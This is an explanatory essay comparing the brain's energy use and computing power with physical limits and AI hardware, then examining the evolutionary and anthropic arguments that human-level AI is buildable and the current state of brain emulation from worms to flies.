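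A rough calculation shows why precision takes a lot of energy. If N particles cross on average, chance makes the number vary by about √N. To tell 256 levels apart, which is eight bits of precision, the gap between levels, N/256, must be at least √N, so N must be at least 256², or about 65,000. Cannell's own calculation gives about 100,000 particles. At about 0.1 electronvolts each, that is 1.6 × 10^−15 joules per event, or about 0.16 watts for the whole brain. The best evidence for this account is that roughly 100,000 ions cross the membrane at a typical synapse.

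Wiring costs more. Cannell treats a nerve fibre as a chain of molecule-sized elements, each of which must lose a little energy to pass on a bit. He puts the loss at about 10^−19 joules per bit per nanometre. With 10^9 metres (10^18 nanometres) of fibre carrying about ten bits a second, the brain's wiring needs at least

10 × 10^18 × 10^−19 = 1 watt.

He estimates that the brain uses about ten watts in all, so it would be within about a factor of ten of the minimum for a device of its kind.

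The figure of eight bits per synapse is a weak point in Cannell's estimate. Measurements in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, suggest about five bits, which by the rough calculation above takes only about 1,000 particles. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than eight bits, but argues that the few precise ones account for most of the energy. In any case, the wiring makes up a larger share of his total than the synapses do.

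### Thermodynamic limits and engineering limits

DaemonicSigil's blog post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) replied that physics doesn't require a computer to multiply the way a synapse does. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, tens of thousands of times less energy than the analog method needs. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever catches it can recover the energy that set it moving.

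The two also disagree about reliability. Cannell says a dependable bit needs up to one electronvolt, about 50 times the Landauer limit, because thermal noise would otherwise flip it. DaemonicSigil agrees that a circuit needs that much energy to hold the bit, but says the circuit could recover most of it afterwards.

Cannell answered that he meant the limit for conventional computers, which throw away the energy of every bit, as brains also do, and he agreed that he should always say so. Recovering the energy requires reversible computing, in which circuits avoid erasing information. Very few researchers work on it, and Cannell doubts that it will be practical at ordinary temperatures, because a machine that never erases anything also keeps its errors.

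The size of the gap therefore depends on which minimum one chooses. The table puts the brain's energy use at 2 × 10^−13 joules per event.

| Minimum for one synaptic event | Energy (joules) | The brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^−21 | 70 million times as much |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication | 5 × 10^−20 | 4 million times as much |
| Analog 8-bit multiplication | 1.6 × 10^−15 | about 120 times as much |
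| Analog multiplication and Cannell's wiring cost | 1.2 × 10^−14 | about 17 times as much |

The last figure is 17 and not ten mainly because the table credits the brain with 20 watts, twice as much as Cannell does.

In 2023 a reader of the forum LessWrong, where both essays appeared, posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One commenter there asked how a synapse could be near the limit when it pumps thousands of ions across a membrane for every pulse and each ion's crossing is irreversible. Cannell replied that the large number of ions makes the synapse more precise. His reply explains why an analog synapse needs so many ions, but not why a machine would use analog synapses.

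*brain efficiency cannell prize contest award ceremony* announced four winners. One had worked through the example of an ordinary coaxial cable, which loses less energy than Cannell's bound on wires allows. The organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, said the contest had left him "much more skeptical" of them, and he thought the model of wires as chains of tiny computers was probably invalid. A thick cable would not fit inside a brain or a chip, so wiring may still use a lot of energy where space is short. But that energy loss would come from packing thin wires tightly together, which is an engineering problem, and engineers can choose to build a larger machine.

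Cannell's claim is most convincing when limited to biology. Evolution seems to have made the brain energy-efficient, given that it is built from slow cells and leaky fibres and has to fit inside a skull. That doesn't show that a different kind of machine couldn't do better.

### The brain's computing power

To compare brains with computers, researchers need to estimate how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of making this estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

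The method Carlsmith trusts most starts from the brain's mechanisms. If 10^13 to 10^15 pulses pass through synapses each second, and a computer needs between one and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each, then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough. Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

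The third method uses the Landauer limit. Twenty watts can pay for at most

20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

bit erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The fourth method looks at how much information moves around inside the brain, but Carlsmith did not check those estimates in detail. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

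In 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could already do 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17. A computer also needs enough memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich found that a large brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He did not have that much memory, so his program had to recompute the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

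A commenter on the prize contest objected to comparing FLOP/s directly with synaptic events. A computer rated at a million FLOP/s can multiply a million pairs of numbers in a second, but a brain can't, however many synaptic events occur in it. The objection is fair against anyone who calls a computer "equal" to a brain because the two numbers match. It has less force against Carlsmith, who asks only how much computing would be enough to perform the same tasks, given the right software. That software might need much less computing than the brain uses, since a machine doesn't have to work through a problem the way the brain does.

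### Using more electricity

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that a superintelligence's computations would need far more energy than human civilisation can supply, at least with present-day semiconductors. The paper contrasts the brain's 12 watts with the 21 million watts of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer.

Frontier did far more computing than Carlsmith thinks a brain needs. It performed 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10^10 operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 12 kilowatts, which costs a little over a dollar an hour if electricity is ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The top of Carlsmith's main range, 10^17 FLOP/s, takes 1.2 megawatts. A single mind would need 12 gigawatts, the output of about a dozen large power stations, only if it required 10^21 FLOP/s, which he thinks is very probably more than enough. The energy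 argument therefore works only if the brain's computing power is near the top of the estimates, or if superintelligence needs vastly more computing than a brain.

These figures leave out the energy needed to fetch data, which can be much higher than the energy needed for arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* quotes an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids much of this energy use by storing the strength of each connection at the synapse that uses it. Cannell calculates that a graphics chip that had to read a brain-sized network from memory 100 times a second would need about 300 kilowatts for the reading alone. But one reading can serve many copies of the network at once, so the energy per copy falls sharply when hundreds of them run together.

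A data centre can draw far more power than a brain. Frontier's power supply would run a million human brains, and that of a one-gigawatt site 50 million. If a machine used 1,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work, the gigawatt site could still do the work of 50,000 brains. The power available at one site is growing along with the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

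Commenters on the prize announcement disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that if an AI had a person's abilities and used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. Cannell replied that at 20 kilowatts each, all the energy the world produces would support only about 250 million such machines. Both points are correct. Energy efficiency affects how many machines people can afford to run, and it matters a great deal for battery-powered robots, but it does not limit how intelligent a single machine can be if a power station supplies it.

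A machine that used a million times as much energy as a brain might be only slightly more capable, because intelligence may grow slowly with computing power. We can't infer how quickly it grows from the brain's efficiency per watt.

### Speed

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 100 metres a second. Chips run at about a billion cycles a second, and signals travel along their wires at around half the speed of light. On both measures a chip is about a million times faster.

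This does not make machines think a million times faster than people, because the brain does so much at each step. A person can recognise a face in less than half a second. That leaves time for perhaps a hundred neurons to fire one after another, but billions work in parallel. A chip with far fewer working parts has to go through many cycles to do the same job.

Cannell thinks the brain is slow because running faster takes more energy. An artificial brain with equally efficient synapses would use about ten watts at the brain's top rate of a thousand steps a second, ten kilowatts at a million, and ten megawatts at a billion. The fastest version would be hotter than the surface of the sun if it were packed into a skull. But ten megawatts is a modest load for a data centre, which can spread the hardware out to cool it.

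Spreading a machine out increases delays, because signals have further to travel. Light takes about a third of a microsecond to cross a hall 100 metres long. If each step of a calculation has to wait for a result from the far end, the machine can take at most about three million such steps a second. That is still thousands of times faster than neurons fire.

The brain's output is also slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about ten bits of information a second. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded memorises the cube's arrangement in about five and a half seconds. There are about 4 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying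 one takes 65 bits, which gives a rate of about 12 bits a second. The senses, by contrast, take in roughly a billion bits a second.

By the same measure, a language model that writes 400 characters a second produces 400 bits a second, 40 times the human rate. This rate doesn't account for the quality of the output. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a pawn has produced only a few bits, however good the move is. The measure also leaves out the constant small muscle adjustments that keep a typist upright. Zheng and Meister's estimate is best read as evidence that people are very far from any physical limit on how fast a thinker can make decisions and communicate what it knows.

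### Size, birth and food

Evolution has made brains larger than ours. According to figures Cannell collected, long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the part of the cortex most involved in complex thought, compared with about 20 billion in people. Elephants have about 250 billion neurons in the whole brain, roughly three times as many as people, but only about six billion are in the neocortex. So the human brain is not as large as a brain can be, and size alone does not determine intelligence.

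A larger brain causes several problems for a human body. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, which is narrow because humans walk upright. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this conflict the obstetrical dilemma. At birth the brain is less than a third of its adult size, so the pelvis does not strictly limit how large an adult brain can be. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that the mother's energy supply, more than her pelvis, determines when a baby is born.

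The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and *Energy efficiency and coding of neural network* suggests that this demand was large enough to shape how the brain evolved. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues calculated in 2014 that at around age five, the brain uses as much energy as two thirds of the body's resting consumption, and that children's bodies grow slowest at about the time their brains need the most energy.

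Larger brains also need disproportionately more wiring. Neurons in the cortex form a folded sheet, and the fibres that connect distant parts of it fill the space underneath, which has to grow faster than the sheet. According to *Beyond scaling* (2026), rodents deal with this by staying small, primates by keeping long-range connections to a smaller share of their neurons, and birds by having a different layout altogether. The paper describes a similar problem in current AI. In a standard language model, every token can draw on every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation for these interactions. AI designers can adopt some of the same remedies as animals, such as letting each part of a network communicate with only a few others.

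In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a general test for claims that some change would improve on evolution's design, which is to ask why evolution has not already made it. Sometimes the change had drawbacks that matter less now. A brain that needed 20% more food could have been fatal in a famine, but the extra food hardly matters to someone with plenty to eat. Sometimes selection favored something else, such as having many surviving children, which does not require a talent for quantum theory. And some designs were out of evolution's reach. No animal has metal wires for nerves, because no series of small, useful changes leads from salt water and fat to copper.

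The same test also gives reason to doubt that the brain can be easily improved. If a small genetic change made people much cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have spread long ago. People who build machines are much less constrained, because their designs don't have to start from an existing brain, run on the energy in a forager's diet or fit through the birth canal. These biological limits explain why human intelligence might have stopped growing well below what physics allows, but we can't use them to estimate how much further intelligence could go.

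### Forethought's estimate of the remaining room

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient. At the Landauer limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so the best possible chip that erases information could do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement.

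If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, as Carlsmith's estimate implies, it achieves 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That is only five times Forethought's figure for chips and 600,000 times below the limit. Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, and the figure for chips leaves out much of the energy that memory uses. Still, the comparison casts doubt on the common belief that brains are vastly more efficient than computers per operation.

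Forethought expects only about two of the six orders of magnitude to come from chips of the present kind. This roughly matches Cannell's view that graphics chips are within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limits. The other four require devices that dissipate almost no energy beyond the Landauer minimum, and nobody knows how to make them. Making more chips, powered by energy collected on Earth, could add about five orders of magnitude. Forethought gets this figure by multiplying a hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar power.

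Software is the largest item, at about 12 orders of magnitude, and the least certain. The figure is an estimate of how much less computing a perfect training method would need than current methods do, with the human brain as a halfway mark.

### Training compute and a human lifetime

People learn from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Brains also use less energy. Training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, and a 20-watt brain uses only about five in its first 30 years. But a company has to train a model only once, however many copies it runs.

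Forethought compares the computing a brain does over a human life with the computing needed to train an AI model. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or a little over 30 years. In early 2025, Forethought assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, because it expected the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 to be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, the training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a human life.

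The brain is probably not a perfect learner either. People spend little of their time studying, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing new. A brain also has about 100,000 synapses for every second of its first 30 years, whereas developers usually train language models on many more tokens than the models have adjustable connections. Forethought cites an estimate that better data and algorithms could improve on the brain by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Added to the first 5, that makes 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

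The 10^29 figure looked doubtful within months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times more computing than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but it used less than GPT-4.5, its predecessor.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong. Another participant pointed out that the largest models could have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" of them. Replacing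 10^29 with 10^26 changes the calculation as follows.

| | Forethought, 2025 | With Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training an AI model | 10^29 FLOP | under 10^26 FLOP |
| A human lifetime | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Gap between them | 5 orders of magnitude | under 2 |
| Room for improvement on the brain | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Total room for better software | 9 to 15, midpoint 12 | at most 6 to 12, midpoint 9 |

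The gap between machine training and a human lifetime shrinks from a factor of 100,000 to less than 100, and the total for software and chips falls from about 18 orders of magnitude to about 15.

The number is smaller because developers are already much closer to the brain's efficiency than Forethought expected, not because the ceiling is lower. On Forethought's assumptions, a perfect method could still train a mind like a person's with between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP.

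Taken literally, the range also shows how speculative the upper estimate is. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would take about a day to perform 10^20 FLOP and a tenth of a second to perform 10^14. An ideal student with ideal textbooks could conceivably fit an education into a day, but an education in a tenth of a second is very hard to believe, because 10^14 operations are barely enough to adjust each of a brain's synapses once. Some efficiency gains might appear only in much larger training runs, where this objection would not apply, but nobody has shown that they add up to ten orders of magnitude.

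The gap of 100 is uncertain. If a brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime is 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less computing than that. If it does 10^13 FLOP/s, the gap could be as large as 10,000. The comparison also assumes that the model and the person end up equally able, but the models know far more than any person and still make mistakes that most people would not. The 10^24 FLOP cover only learning after birth, not the evolution that produced the abilities children are born with.

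## What evolution and brain emulation show about buildability

Physics seems to allow machines much more capable than the human brain, but engineers still have to find a design for one. One reason to expect that they can is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. They also might not need a new design if they can copy a brain in enough detail.

### The evolutionary argument

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) traces the evolutionary argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared machine intelligence with heavier-than-air flight in 1976. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people mastered it, and Moravec thought intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence about machine intelligence. Chalmers later argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means,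 and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* develops the comparison through an imagined debate about flying machines. A sceptic argues that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers might have to improve aircraft through generation after generation of crashes. But people flew soon after engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Flight is a favourable example, though, because engineers succeeded at it. A bacterium can copy itself from sugar and minerals in about half an hour, and nobody has built a machine that does the same.

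The example of evolution also does not show what engineers are missing. Moravec thought it was mainly computing power, about a million times more than computers had in 1976. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied that even a billion times more might not be enough with the ideas of the day, and that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. The fastest computers are now about ten billion times faster than those of 1976, but the ideas have also changed, so it is hard to tell which view was closer to the truth.

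Shulman and Bostrom find two different arguments in the appeal to evolution. The argument from problem difficulty runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

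Step 3 requires evidence from a source other than evolution about how good engineers are at solving such problems. Shulman and Bostrom observe that someone with enough confidence in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two steps but relies on the claim that engineers could run evolution itself on a computer. A genetic algorithm makes many random variants of a program, keeps those that do best on a test, and repeats the process. If computers could soon do as much variation and selection as nature did, engineers would not have to understand intelligence to produce it.

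### The cost of replaying evolution

A genetic algorithm usually uses most of its computation to test variants. To test a brain, a computer has to run it, so Shulman and Bostrom estimate how many neurons were alive at any one time. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, together they have 10^24. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, giving 10^25. Humans add little to the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so replaying their history in one year would mean running these neurons up to a billion times faster than they ran in nature.

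The remaining input is the computing needed for each neuron, which depends on how much detail matters.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Computer needed for a one-year replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s |
| Many separate parts in each neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s |

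Shulman and Bostrom print a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure is right, but the lower one appears to be a slip, since

10^25 × 10^9 × 1 = 10^34.

The 10^31 figure would be right only if each neuron needed a thousandth of an operation per second. Correcting it to 10^34 strengthens their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest computer at the time, Japan's K computer, did 10^16 FLOP/s, and they assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would almost reach 10^31 FLOP/s in a century but would take about 120 years to reach 10^34.

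A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the replay would take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so even the smallest replay would take at least 3 × 10^15 times as much computing as training one of them. Better chips alone could not close the gap. Even at the efficiency limit Forethought calculated for chips that erase information, a computer running at 10^34 FLOP/s would draw more than 15 times as much power as all of humanity uses.

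Engineers could surely do better than copy evolution step by step. Much of natural selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could test for intelligence directly and set problems of gradually increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings might come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would bring the lower estimate for replaying evolution below the computation used to train a current model, but a saving of 5 would leave it out of reach. The estimate may also omit some computation, because the simulated animals need a world to live in. Simulating a physically realistic world would be utterly infeasible, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that one would be needed.

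The calculation is therefore most useful as a rough upper bound, which is how some forecasters use it. Developers of current AI avoid the search by adjusting a network's connections in whatever direction reduces its errors, which is far more efficient than trying random changes. They also train the network on text written by people, whose intelligence has already evolved.

### Why every civilisation sees a success

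Both versions of the argument assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. But it could have been very improbable even though it evolved on the only inhabited planet anyone has studied. Shulman and Bostrom show why by comparing two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life reach it. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does.

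Every civilisation that looks into its own past finds that evolution produced it, however unlikely this was, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to notice. This bias is called an observation selection effect. It matters for AI because if evolution needed a one-in-10^1000 stroke of luck to produce intelligence, engineers who had to match that luck could search forever without success.

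The reasoning assumes a universe large enough for the lucky planet to exist. The observable universe has perhaps 10^24 planets. If there were nothing beyond it, odds of one in 10^1000 would almost certainly have left it without observers, so the existence of people would be strong evidence against such odds. But many cosmologists think the whole universe is far larger, and it may be infinite.

### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

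Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

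With SSA alone, heads and tails are equally likely until you see your room number. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails, so the probability of heads rises to

1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101.

With SIA, you start out thinking tails is 100 times more likely than heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at 50% for each.

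SSA and SIA lead to very different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so its evolution on Earth is no evidence either way. SIA favours easy evolution by a factor of 10^1000, because easy evolution produces that many times more planets with observers like us. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore dismiss biologists' evidence for hard evolution even if it favoured that view by a trillion trillion to one.

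SIA makes it almost impossible that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, which is all the evolutionary argument requires. It does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth with no sign of other intelligent life.

Many people distrust SIA because it settles factual questions almost without evidence. For example, anyone who gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that there are. SIA can also make it very likely that we live in a computer simulation, provided that simulated people could be conscious, since they could vastly outnumber everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom note that the simulation conclusion would be a further reason to think advanced AI is feasible, but it will hardly persuade anyone who already doubts SIA,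 so it makes sense to ask what the biological evidence shows without SIA.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that the steps leading to human intelligence happened once, among our ancestors. So if something similar happened in other animals, those steps were probably not very hard.

Learning, memory and tool use evolved several times from very simple beginnings. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The human line split from the crow line about 300 million years ago and from the elephant line about 100 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, and elephants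 have passed mirror tests of self-recognition.

In slides on the subject that MIRI published, Shulman gives three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or a chimpanzee and that of a person. Or the common ancestor may, by exceptional luck, have had a nervous system that was easy to extend.

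The last possibility is hard to exclude, because all these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor. For comparison, eyes evolved separately in many groups of animals, but all rely on light-sensitive proteins that an early common ancestor already had. Still, engineers can model individual neurons quite well, and they know far more about nervous systems than about how the first one arose.

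A hard step between apes and people would be a more serious problem for the evolutionary argument. No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. People have taken over much of the planet and may have driven their closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. Anatomy also gives some reason to doubt that there was a hard step. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found in 2009 that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. This suggests that the human brain is a larger version of an existing design, although small changes in wiring could still have been important.

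### Hard steps

The timing of evolution also provides evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably become uninhabitable in about another billion years as the Sun grows brighter. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the time intelligence typically takes to evolve has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, people should find themselves on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it evolves on only a few, exceptionally lucky planets.

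He suggested that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. A hard step, as Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines it, is one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If there are n such steps and each can happen only after the one before, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the fraction that have succeeded by time t is therefore

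(t/T)^n.

People appeared after roughly 80% of Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, 21% (0.8^7) of planets that produce intelligence would have done so this early. With 20 steps the figure is about 1%, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion. Carter first proposed only one or two steps, because he expected Earth to remain habitable for ten billion years. Later estimates of a shorter habitable period fit a larger number of steps.

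The timing limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that explains why. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails. In the rare successful attempts, each of the three hardest locks takes about 0.2 to 0.3 hours, because an attempt in which any of them took much longer would have failed. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about as long in a successful attempt. Likewise, the history of life on Earth could contain a step that succeeds on one planet in 10^1000, and we couldn't tell from the timing.

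But the timing makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened close together. Suppose there were five and the last was the appearance of human intelligence. The other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 4 × 6/4,500, or half a percent. So there was probably at most one hard step between apes and people.

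### The reassessment by Mills and colleagues

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They look at five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and humans.

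Their main argument is that environmental conditions delayed evolution. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached this level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. Fire needs more, about 88% of today's level. Complex cells and animals also need some oxygen, and there was almost none for the first half of Earth's history. If each step came fairly soon after conditions allowed it, humans could have appeared late without great luck. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason for such a delay.

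Each candidate step seems to have happened only once, which supporters of hard steps take as a sign that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first lineage to succeed may have left no room for others, or other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. For example, plants and most algae owe their photosynthesis to a single cell that absorbed a bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists thought this event was unique until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had absorbed another bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

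Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any particular step might have waited for oxygen or something similar, but says their account leaves two facts unexplained. First, the gaps between the major steps are roughly equal to each other and to the time Earth has left, as the hard-steps model predicts. Second, the universe looks empty. If nothing up to the human stage is improbable, something must stop almost every civilisation from spreading far enough for others to see it. The second point is stronger, because the spacing depends on a handful of events that people chose in hindsight.

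The dispute matters less for AI than for the search for life elsewhere. If Mills and colleagues are right, human intelligence was not very hard to evolve, as the evolutionary argument assumes. If Hanson is right, the hard steps may well have been the origin of life or of complex cells, which engineers don't have to reproduce. Only a hard step in the evolution of brains would suggest that engineers might also find intelligence hard to build. The animal evidence and the timing leave few points at which such a step could have occurred, but they don't rule it out.

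### Emulation from worm to mouse

Brain emulation would let engineers use evolution's result without repeating its search. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts emulation with simulation, which matches a brain's outputs but not necessarily the internal causes behind them. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary did not mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember or say that it did not remember.

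To emulate a brain, researchers need to map how its neurons connect, record what they do in a living animal, and build a model that fits both. They are much further along on some of these tasks than on others. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with standard estimates of neuron counts.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten individuals | About half |
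| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | All imaged, tracing under way | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | A tiny sample |

Biologists published the first wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s nervous system in 1986. Forty years later, models of the worm in a simulated body reproduce some of its behaviours, but none comes close to reproducing all of them. So a complete map of a very small nervous system has not been enough to emulate the animal fully.

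The fruit fly's brain is far larger. The first complete map, published in 2024, covers almost 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, according to Neuroscience News' *First Full Brain Map of Adult Fruit Fly Created*. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model. The model is simple, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold, and all the neurons have identical settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the team found by trial and error. Yet when the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are necessary for a fly to start feeding.

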